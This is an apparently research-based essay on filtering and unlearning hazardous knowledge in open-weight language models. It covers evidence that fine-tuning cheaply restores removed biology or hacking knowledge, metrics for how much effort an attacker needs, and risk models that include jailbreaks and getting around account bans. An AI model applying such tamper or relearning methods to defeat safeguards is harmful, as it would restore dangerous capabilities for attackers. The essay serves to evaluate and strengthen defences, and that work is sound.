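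Tests of removal can easily overstate s. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, argues that good results on standard benchmarks show only that a model suppresses the knowledge under restricted conditions, not that it is secure against someone who knows which method the developer used and adapts to it. Unlearned models have consistently held up badly when researchers have made serious attempts to attack them. Filtering training data can also leave knowledge behind. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson examined Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans. They found that its internal values still carried signals about the effects of viral mutations, at a level comparable to a model without such filtering. The researchers call filtering "a useful first step", and add that Evo 2's predictions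 are too unreliable to be easily weaponised.

Even a perfect filter would not guarantee that the filtered knowledge is slow to recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that leaving out an independent set of harmful text can reduce the mutual information between that text and the model's weights to zero, meaning the weights reveal nothing about the text. But how quickly the model learns the text later depends on other things, such as the related knowledge it can draw on and how sharply its predictions change when its weights do. Two models can therefore have the same mutual information with the text and respond very differently to the same attack.

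Defenders can respond by testing the model after an attack. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave the biology version web browsing during training. The fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk level for biology. This kind of test measures only the protection that remains after the attack, and it can miss attacks that nobody has invented yet.

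Few developers report doing anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned some curation of data for safety, none mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with a published tampering test. Developers may have done more than they reported. But if many of them release weights without checking whether the safeguards can survive tampering, p is probably close to 1 for those developers, and false reassurance is mostly a danger for more cautious developers and for regulators.

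Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows how a modest reduction in hacking ability can sound like a large one. The company said it had curbed the model's hacking ability and planned to publish the weights by November 4. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, says Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from later training exercises. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, against 90.5 percent for a version without the removal. It failed twice as often, but it still outperformed Moonshot's previous model. The removal limited the improvement between releases, but publishing the weights would still make more hacking ability widely available.

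### Kyle O'Brien's change of mind

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, now shares several of these worries. The paper reported in 2025 that a filtered model could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A footnote played the problem down, suggesting that the model would probably add little for an attacker with a search tool, who could use the tool without the model.

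In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, since attackers can retrain them or put the missing material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not hold up as models improved. In his view, a robust method would have to stop a model from learning the target knowledge through later training and from reasoning about it when it is supplied in the prompt. He thought this needed new science, not just more of the known techniques, and urged open-weight developers to invest in it immediately.

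He also feared that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering. It discussed the limitations but emphasized what filtering could do, when it should have stressed that filtering falls short against people who have the model's weights. The University of Oxford press release was even more optimistic.

O'Brien blamed the footnote on poor forecasting and on thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, although he already knew how to code, he was getting "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock. This is one person's experience in software, where an agent can run a program and see immediately whether it works. It is weaker evidence about laboratory biology, where a test may take days and needs a person to carry it out. But it undermines the footnote's reasoning, because someone who has all the relevant information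 may still gain a great deal from a model that can act on it.

The same experience weakens the critics' claim that models add little to what is online, but it also gives them a better argument. If an agent can read up on a subject and then do much of the work, its general ability is what helps the attacker, and a developer can't filter that out without ruining the product. This doesn't overturn the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering resisted retraining far better than the unlearning methods tested against it, but O'Brien changed his view of how much that resistance is worth.

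Most replies to O'Brien discussed whether companies really behave this way. One reader had seen little from open-weight developers about filtering and asked which companies did. Another had become more optimistic about filtering. A third thought the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release a poor model under the same name as a good one, to gain an easy reputation for openness.

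O'Brien answered with the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro. He wrote that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", because the reduction on its private tests looked weak and the headlines left that out. He also found it hard to call the model inconsequential, since its benchmark scores were level with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The reader disputed that comparison and predicted that Moonshot would eventually publish the weights of a lesser model than the one it was demonstrating. If the reader is right about the industry, weak filters do little damage because they come with weak models, whereas O'Brien's view implies that they come with some of the most capable models anyone can download.

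### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to three factual questions.

- What does recovery cost? Critics usually quote the price of processor time, which is tens of dollars for small models. Defenders point to the text, the skill and the failed attempts that this price leaves out. Both can be right about their own part of the bill. The open points are how much the text costs in subjects where no public database supplies it, how the total grows for the largest models, and how much of the skill a coding agent can now provide.

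- How much does the missing knowledge matter? The useful comparison is between an informed model and an ignorant one when both can search the web, and when the person using them has a realistic level of skill. If the informed model is much more helpful, removal protects something even though the facts are public. If the two are about equal, a perfect and permanent filter would achieve little.

- Does each attacker have to pay? If every attacker must restore the knowledge separately, even a moderate cost excludes some of them. If one person does the work and posts the result, everyone else pays only for a download. A cost of $50,000 would deter most individuals but not every company, government or well-funded hobbyist, and the person who pays it need not intend any harm. The total then matters mainly for how long it takes until the first restored copy appears.

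## How to measure the effort that remains

Researchers report the remaining effort in several units, and a result in one unit often can't be converted into another. An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. An engineer restores removed knowledge to an open-weight model with 2,000 fine-tuning steps. Each step uses 32 examples of about 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 32 million tokens. If the developer pretrained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the attack takes about 0.0003 percent of the original computation. At half a cent a step, the processor time costs $10. The engineer also spends 60 hours collecting text, fixing software and abandoning runs that fail. A researcher could truthfully report the effort as 2,000 steps, $10 of processor time, or a week and a half of specialist work.

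### Steps, examples and tokens

A fine-tuning step is one adjustment of the model's weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines the step count formally as a hitting time. The researcher first fixes the attack: which weights it changes, which algorithm adjusts them, how large each adjustment is, and how it samples the training examples. Let L be the model's average loss on the attacker's data (its error in predicting that data), θₜ the weights after t steps, and ε a target chosen in advance. The hitting time is then

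τ = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

where E averages over any randomness in the attack. A hitting time describes one model under one attack, and a different attack on the same model gives a different number. The paper also shows that an attacker can rewrite a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but the step count changes, which raises doubts about how much of the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* came from missing knowledge.

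Training steps are easy to count, and they allow a fair comparison when researchers run the same attack on two similar models. They are a poor measure of a real attacker's total cost, because processor time may be a tiny part of it. A step also takes more computation when the model is larger or the step includes more examples.

The count also depends on the target score, because a model might regain most of a lost test score quickly and take far longer to regain the rest. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure that covers an unlimited retraining run, which researchers approximate with a finite number of steps. Its theoretical bounds require the loss to be strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The loss of a large language model doesn't have that shape, so the bounds can't guarantee how long a real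 attack on one would take.

Counting examples or tokens gives a better estimate of how much text an attacker needs than counting steps does. Confusing examples with steps can make results look further apart than they are. Casper and colleagues describe a gap between developers' results and outside tests. Some of this gap may come from the units, because the developers count examples and the testers count steps. At 32 examples a step, 10,000 examples is about 313 steps.

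A token count doesn't show how much text an attacker must collect, because the attacker can train on the same text repeatedly. A run of 32 million tokens might use 32 million different tokens or repeat 1 million tokens 32 times, and 1 million tokens are much easier to collect. The count also doesn't reflect how rare the text is. An attacker could download a million tokens of open-access journal articles in an afternoon, but might never obtain a million tokens of unpublished laboratory notes.

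### Computation as a share of the original training

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the attack's computation as a fraction of pretraining's is roughly the number of tokens it processes divided by the number used in pretraining. This fraction shows how much less computation it takes to restore the knowledge than to train a similar model from scratch.

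The share depends on how much training the developer did as well as how much the attacker does. If the developer in the example had pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the share would be half as large, although the attacker would do the same work. A small share can also be a lot of money. A tenth of a percent of a $100 million training run is $100,000.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for its largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. To get this figure, the researchers measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text. They then used a series of unfiltered models to estimate how much pretraining compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly, which was about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used. Removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, gave a slowdown of only about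 30 times.

The factor of 7,000 is a good measure of how far filtering sets a model back, but it doesn't mean that recovering the filtered knowledge takes 7,000 times as much effort as it would otherwise. The model has already learned English, general biology and much else from the rest of its training, so an attacker only has to teach it the missing medicine.

### Money, hours and skill

Expressing effort in money can combine processor time, equipment, text and labour in one figure. In the opening example, the engineer's 60 hours would cost $6,000 at $100 an hour, so processor time is less than 1 percent of the total. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading hosted models reliably, and found a difference of more than a hundredfold.

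Prices change, however, and attackers face different expenses and risks. A person who owns a suitable processor pays only for electricity. A terrorist who needs an engineer can't advertise for one, and each person approached might go to the police.

Hours of expert work include much of the effort that processor bills omit, such as debugging and failed attempts. But the first person to find a working method may need months, while the next can follow published instructions in an afternoon. A useful report gives both times and the background of whoever did the work. A task that takes a machine-learning engineer ten hours might take three months for a biologist who has never trained a model, or a weekend for a biologist with a coding agent.

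Minimum skill is the least expertise with which someone can restore the knowledge within a given time and budget. Researchers could measure it by giving the task to people with different backgrounds and recording how many succeed. Such tests are expensive, and a single skill level doesn't account for groups that pool different skills. But this measure fits most naturally with estimates of risk, because analysts can estimate how many people have a given level of training. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes this approach to worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-quality attack code, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year.

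There is no standard way to report how much effort an attacker still needs. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, in which studies of tamper resistance use different attacks and metrics and assume different attackers. It tries to fix part of the problem by running nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For hosted models, Anthropic notes that developers and governments also have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

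### From effort to dissuasion

Even a precise measure of the effort required doesn't show how many people it would deter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for working this out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a chosen level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical company that hosts an AI assistant and protects it with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The AI Security Institute introduces the work in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* and says the aim is to connect tests of safeguards with decisions about whether to deploy a model.

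The company first pays a group of people, called a red team, to attack its safeguards. Experts on the threat write harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Each red teamer tries to get useful answers, and the company scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The scores produce a curve for each person showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time. A separate team tests how long it takes to get around account bans, and the company adds that time to the results. It then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

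The company puts this evasion time into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model concerns novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The other inputs are:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- H, the expected harm from each success, in deaths or financial damage
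- f(t), the distribution of how much time t novices are willing to spend
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t with no assistant
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
- Q, the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per unit of time with that unprotected assistant.

Experts estimate the first four, and they use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate the last two. For any version of p(t), the annual risk is

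R = aH ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral weights the chance of success after each length of time by the share of novices who would spend that long, and adds up the results. The company calculates this risk without the assistant, using p_none. (The paper's printed formula has p_pre here, apparently by mistake.) It then works out how the safeguards change p_pre. If getting around them for k requests takes a total time E(k), the new curve satisfies

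p_post(k/Q + E(k)) = p_pre(k/Q)

A novice who has fulfilled k requests has the same chance of success as before, but reaches that point E(k) later. The uplift is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk with no assistant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices make an attempt each year. With an unprotected assistant, a novice has no chance of success before 10 weeks of work and a 5 percent chance after that. If half of them are willing to spend 10 weeks, an average of 2.5 succeed each year. Now suppose that safeguards add 15 weeks of work. If only 10 percent of novices are willing to spend 25 weeks, expected successes fall to 0.5 a year. If novices without any assistant need 30 weeks for the same 5 percent chance, and 6 percent are willing to spend that long, 0.3 succeed. The safeguards have therefore reduced the assistant's uplift from 2.2 successes a year to 0.2. Novices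 are as determined as before, but most run out of the time they were willing to spend.

A company wouldn't always need the full calculation. Clymer and colleagues point out that experts can easily judge a result if getting an answer out of the assistant takes more time than the answer would save. The same comparison is useful for removal, because a sensible attacker won't spend three weeks restoring knowledge that saves one week of work.

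### Assumptions and example output

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year, and that attempts are independent. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. Finally, it assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out cases where the assistant leads more people to try or makes a successful attack deadlier. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a company can choose conservative versions, which overstate the risk.

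The paper's example simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards. Novices begin attempts at random times. At some point, somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the assistant answer any harmful question, and from then on everyone can use it. Risk rises gradually because attempts take time to complete. With the example settings, it takes three months to cross the company's threshold. The company has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

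The three-month figure depends on the chosen settings, so it isn't a finding about any real assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a safety case depends on its details. The most valuable part may be f(t), the willingness to spend time, because reports on tamper resistance usually give the effort an attack requires but not who would be willing to make it.

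### Adapting the model to removal

Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning and training-data curation as methods that shape what a model can do, separate from the safeguards in their example, which control access to it. Their calculation could still work for removal, with E(k) as the time needed to restore the knowledge, but several parts would have to change.

The most important change is that E(k) becomes a constant, E₀. On a well-defended hosted assistant, an attacker may have to keep finding new jailbreaks as the company patches old ones, so the evasion time grows with the number of requests. With an open-weight model, the attacker restores the knowledge once, and later requests need no further evasion. In the invented example, a restoration that takes two weeks would lengthen the attempt from 10 weeks to 12. Few novices would drop out during those two extra weeks, however many questions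 they needed to ask.

Some novices might never work out how to fine-tune a model or find the right text, so the calculation needs to include the share of people who would fail to restore the knowledge however long they tried. Others won't realise that anything is missing. A refusal is obvious, but a model without virology knowledge may give a confident wrong answer, and the attacker may lose weeks in the laboratory before discovering the mistake. The calculation would also need to include those weeks, which could be a substantial part of the benefit of removal.

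The red team would have to try every route to the missing knowledge, not only retraining, and report how much effort the easiest one took. It would also have to compare the restored model's answers with those of a model that never lost the knowledge, since the restoration may be incomplete.

A developer can't recall open weights, so it has no equivalent of the one-month response. A three-month delay between a breakthrough and a rise in risk would help only defenders outside the company. The developer has to show before release that the risk would stay acceptable even after attackers improve their methods. The assumption that attempts are independent also fails if one attacker shares a restored copy with others.

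### A formula for the two disputes

A much simpler formula leaves out time altogether. It is an illustration of how the main quantities fit together, not a way to forecast attacks. Let N be the number of attackers, p0 the chance that one of them succeeds without the removed knowledge, and p1 the chance with it. In both cases the attacker can also use the internet and the rest of what the model knows. If a share r of attackers ends up with the knowledge anyway, rN of them have a chance of p1 and the rest have a chance of p0. This gives

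expected successes = N × [p0 + r(p1 − p0)]

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers (N), and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding without the knowledge (p0) and a 3 percent chance with it (p1). If the developer removes nothing, every attacker has the knowledge and 30 succeed on average. If the developer removes it and a fifth of attackers recover it, r is 0.2 and the expected number is 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02), or 14. If every attacker recovers it, r is 1 and the expected number is 30 again. Even perfect removal would leave an average of 10 successes, because 1 percent of attackers succeed without the knowledge.

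Removal prevents N(1 − r)(p1 − p0) successes. The table gives this number for 1,000 attackers and a p0 of 1 percent.

| Recovery share r | p1 = 1.1% | p1 = 3% | p1 = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

A developer who compares removal methods only by how well they resist tampering could protect the wrong subject. Removal that nine in ten attackers can undo still prevents 10 successes if the knowledge is very useful, while removal that only one in five can undo prevents fewer than one if the knowledge hardly matters.

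Most of the dispute about removal concerns r and p1 − p0. Supporters expect r to be low, while critics expect it to be close to 1 among people capable of an attack. The objection that the knowledge is already online amounts to a claim that p1 − p0 is close to zero. Supporters need both r to be well below 1 and p1 − p0 to be substantial, because removal achieves almost nothing if r is near 1 or p1 is near p0.

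The units of residual friction matter because they help analysts estimate r. If recovery requires C units of some resource, r is roughly the share of attackers able and willing to spend that much. Raising C helps only if the increase puts it beyond what many of them can or will spend. For example, an increase from $2,000 to $50,000 would put recovery beyond the budget of every novice, as Clymer and colleagues define the term. Analysts know much less about what attackers will pay than about what processors cost. Goldstein and Sastry observe in *The PPOu Framework* that it is often unclear whether concerns about malicious use misjudge its likelihood and severity.

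Estimating the other quantity, p1 − p0, also takes care. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an advanced model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. This compares a complete model with no model. After removal, an attacker still has a model that can explain general laboratory methods, write software and summarise papers. If the chance of success is 0.5 percent with conventional tools, 1 percent with the incomplete model and 3 percent with the complete one, the complete model's total uplift is 2.5 percentage points, but removal can eliminate only 2 of them. An uplift trial without a model that has had the knowledge removed will usually overstate what removal could achieve.

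### Where the formula misleads

The formula keeps N fixed, although easier attacks may attract more attackers. Suppose 500 more people would try if the complete model were available, which would raise the expected successes without removal to 45. If removal kept N at 1,000 and r at 0.2, it would prevent 31 of them instead of 16. GovAI's bioterrorism report, which covers individuals and very small groups, makes a similar assumption. In its estimates, AI coaching in laboratory work and planning doubles the share of people who would try to make a virus in a given year, both among science and engineering graduates and in the rest of the population. The share stays the same among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. In its report on computer worms, GovAI also expects many actors to take advantage of a lower barrier.

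The formula also treats all attackers as equal, but those who are best at restoring the knowledge may also be best at using it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers are skilled, and that as a group they would achieve 8 successes without the knowledge and 20 with it. The other 900 would achieve 2 without it and 10 with it, so the overall success rates are still 1 and 3 percent. If the 200 people who recover the knowledge include all 100 skilled attackers, the expected number of successes is about 23, not 14. Removal then prevents fewer than half as many successful attacks as the formula predicts.

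GovAI's bioterrorism report addresses part of this problem by dividing people into groups. It assumes that AI coaching would raise the share who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory from about 20 percent to 40 percent among biologists with doctorates, from 1 percent to 11 percent among science and engineering graduates, and from 0.1 percent to 1 percent among everyone else. The biologists gain the most in percentage points, but there are only about 150,000 of them, compared with 20 million science and engineering graduates. These figures are the author's estimates of what a future AI system might do, and they cover all the help the system gives, not just its stored knowledge. A version of this estimate for knowledge removal would also need a separate r for each group.

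Finally, the formula treats every successful attack as equally harmful. GovAI's central estimate for an engineered epidemic that spreads widely is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If skilled attackers tend to cause the worst outcomes and are also the most likely to restore the knowledge, removal could prevent most successful attacks but only a small share of the deaths. To account for this, an analyst has to multiply each group's expected number of successful attacks by the harm one of its attacks would probably cause.

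Even with the added detail, the estimates remain uncertain. GovAI's report estimates that AI coaching would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

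## How much effort it takes to undo unlearning

In most published experiments, a few hundred short examples and a few dollars of processor time are enough to restore most of the knowledge a standard unlearning method removed. Methods from 2026 resist recovery much better in their developers' own tests. But those tests use small budgets, and an earlier method that looked promising lost much of its reported strength when other researchers tested it.

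### Hidden facts and removed facts

Early experiments on recovering unlearned knowledge were flawed because fine-tuning a model on the facts that unlearning targeted may simply teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by using independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help with guessing the rest. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the facts it left out, so if the model does much better than guessing, the information must still have been in the weights.

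The test approximates a stricter definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, here between the unlearned weights and the correct year. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts instead. High accuracy shows that the information survived. Low accuracy shows only that this particular attempt failed to find it.

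They ran the test mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The material included dates of twentieth-century events, questions from WMDP, and questions from MMLU, a test of general ability with exam questions in dozens of subjects. They tried a form of gradient ascent, representation misdirection, and training on wrong answers, and counted only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Fine-tuning on 628 facts restored accuracy on the 157 held-out facts to at least 88 percent of the level the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

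The model made six passes through 628 facts, processing fewer than 4,000 short questions. At 32 questions a step, that is about 120 steps, which would cost about 60 cents at the half a cent a step estimated for the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. Deeb and Roger tried several settings and kept the best, which would bring the total to a few dollars.

The 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker recovers because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent means a score of about 53 percent. A model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing. Measured from that baseline, the attacker has regained about 79 percent of the knowledge.

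Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In the test on historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened representation misdirection until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, and fine-tuning still recovered much of the hidden knowledge.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35 percent after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after representation misdirection. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, a benchmark that inserts facts and then removes them will make unlearning look more durable than it would be for virology knowledge that a model learned in pretraining.

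The test works for separate facts, but not for a skill such as programming, where practising one part helps with the others. A method might also pass by hiding each fact in a different part of the model without removing any. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but gave others. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding.

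These results weaken the defenders' argument that the difficulty of obtaining text is the main barrier. When unlearning only hides knowledge, an attacker needs some text on the subject, but it doesn't have to include the hidden facts, because they are still in the model.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR, the tamper-resistant training described earlier, aims to make the retraining harder. In a 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues tested it against 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the 2025 conference version, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps and reported testing it against 26 attacks.

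TAR's published results are still much better than those of ordinary unlearning. An unprotected model scored 70.5 percent on WMDP's biology questions. TAR reduced this to 28.1 percent, and the score averaged 35.2 percent after 26 attacks. With representation misdirection, the attacks raised the score from 31.2 to 64.9 percent. Attackers therefore regained about 17 percent of the lost accuracy against TAR and 86 percent against representation misdirection. But TAR also cut the model's score on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can keep the best result.

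Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of the same attacks on the released TAR model, using the original code. They repeated each attack five times with different random seeds, and changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. Results also changed sharply when they used different software for the same fine-tuning, slightly altered its settings, or changed the format of the test questions. RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to resist becoming harmful, had similar problems. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful of five attacks left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

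Repeating an attack adds to its cost. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, which cost $12.50 at 500 steps a run and half a cent a step. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may raise attackers' costs in some cases, but they study security against the most effective attack and don't try to measure the average cost. They want developers to limit their claims as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

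Some of TAR's resistance may come from damage to the model. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested eleven models, measuring their error rate on WMDP biology and their average score on three general tests every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. It multiplied the two, so a model did well only if it stayed ignorant of the hazardous subject and competent at everything else. TAR came last with 0.145, while a similar Llama model without the defence scored 0.316. TAR's error rate on WMDP averaged about 92 percent, although guessing would give only 75, and its general score averaged 14 percent. A model that does so much worse than chance is probably failing to give usable answers. Each test used only 100 questions, but that can't explain a gap this large.

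Other methods can look resistant for the same reason. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on eleven unlearned versions of a Llama model. Where unlearning had affected the target subject but left the rest of the model mostly intact, retraining raised accuracy substantially, by 27 percentage points for representation misdirection. Versions that regained little after heavy unlearning had already lost much of their general ability. A broken model is useless to attackers and legitimate users alike, so a resistance figure means little without a measure of general ability.

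### Why suppressed knowledge returns cheaply

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive for researchers to compare the result with an unlearned model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain. In one experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50 percent, the same as for a classifier retrained from scratch without them. They then trained both classifiers further on only the remaining pictures. The unlearned classifier's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained classifier's stayed at about 50 percent.

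In tests on a classifier by Siddiqui and colleagues, further training undid many unlearning methods within 10 passes through the data, compared with 300 passes in the original training. The further training must have uncovered knowledge that remained in the classifier, just as harmless text revives unlearned knowledge in language models. The researchers could predict which methods would last longer from how far unlearning had moved the weights from their original values.

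This clearly demonstrates dormant knowledge, but in a very different setting from hazardous biology, since the classifiers had to forget particular pictures instead of a whole field. The effect also depended on the pictures being unusual. With typical ones, the unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike, presumably because both had learned to recognise a typical aeroplane from the other aeroplane pictures.

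*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offer a more detailed explanation. As a language model processes text, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. In biology text, the strongest directions correspond to common English words and broad terms such as "virus", which also appear in harmless text, while the weak directions correspond to specialist content.

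Standard unlearning and an attacker's fine-tuning both mostly change the strong directions. Sondej and colleagues simulated an attack and found that the 50 strongest directions accounted for 34 percent of the change it made. The same directions account for 33 to 41 percent of the change that standard unlearning methods make. The attacker is therefore working on the same part of the model that the developer altered. Unlearning also harms general ability because harmless text relies on those directions too.

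Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of the change in one direction an attack reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is how much the model's representations vary in that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a constant. If c is 0.1, ten steps reverse 63 percent of the change in a direction with a variance of 1, while the same recovery takes 1,000 steps in a direction with a variance of 0.01. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts the length of a real attack. It still suggests that a developer could slow recovery by changing the low-variance directions instead.

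### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

An approach that takes more compute is to discard the old weights and train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether ideal behaviour alone would make unlearning hard to undo. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the English-only model's in both languages, then trained both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs but differ greatly in how much training they need to learn the same material.

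Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher has unlearned Korean and the student starts with random weights, the student learns English from the teacher but has little opportunity to learn the Korean that the teacher no longer produces. In some experiments, the student resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. When the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, a teacher that unlearned poorly produced a less resistant student.

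Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at α = 1 it keeps none of the teacher's weights. The developer then distils until the student regains at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the material it should keep. More damage takes more computation to repair and leaves less hidden knowledge to recover, a relationship that was roughly linear for the Korean task. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

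For a model that cost $100 million to train, 60 to 80 percent would be $60 million to $80 million, which few developers would spend on unlearning alone. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could make the large model unlearn the hazardous subject before distilling it for little extra cost.

The evidence for strong resistance comes from small models that the team trained for the purpose, including a language model with 100 million parameters. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the general-ability score by almost 5 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015 percent of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with more text to find out.

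One unlearning researcher argued in an online discussion that distilling an unlearned model isn't very different from filtering the training data, because the teacher in effect works as the filter. The researcher also thought UNDO's results were underwhelming for the computation involved. A member of the UNDO team replied that a developer can check and correct an unlearned teacher before distilling it, while the effects of a filter become clear only after training. This is a practical advantage even if the two methods are similar in principle.

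### Newer methods that target relearning

Several methods from 2026 try to increase the effort an attacker needs without rebuilding the model. Xiao and colleagues excluded the strong directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so that training mostly changed the weak ones. They combined this with an earlier technique that removes strong directions from each weight update, and used Deeb and Roger's test to evaluate the combination on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0 percent on the biology questions, 57.6 percent on cybersecurity and 65.1 percent on general ability.

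| Subject | Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining | General ability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Representation misdirection | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology | Earlier technique | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
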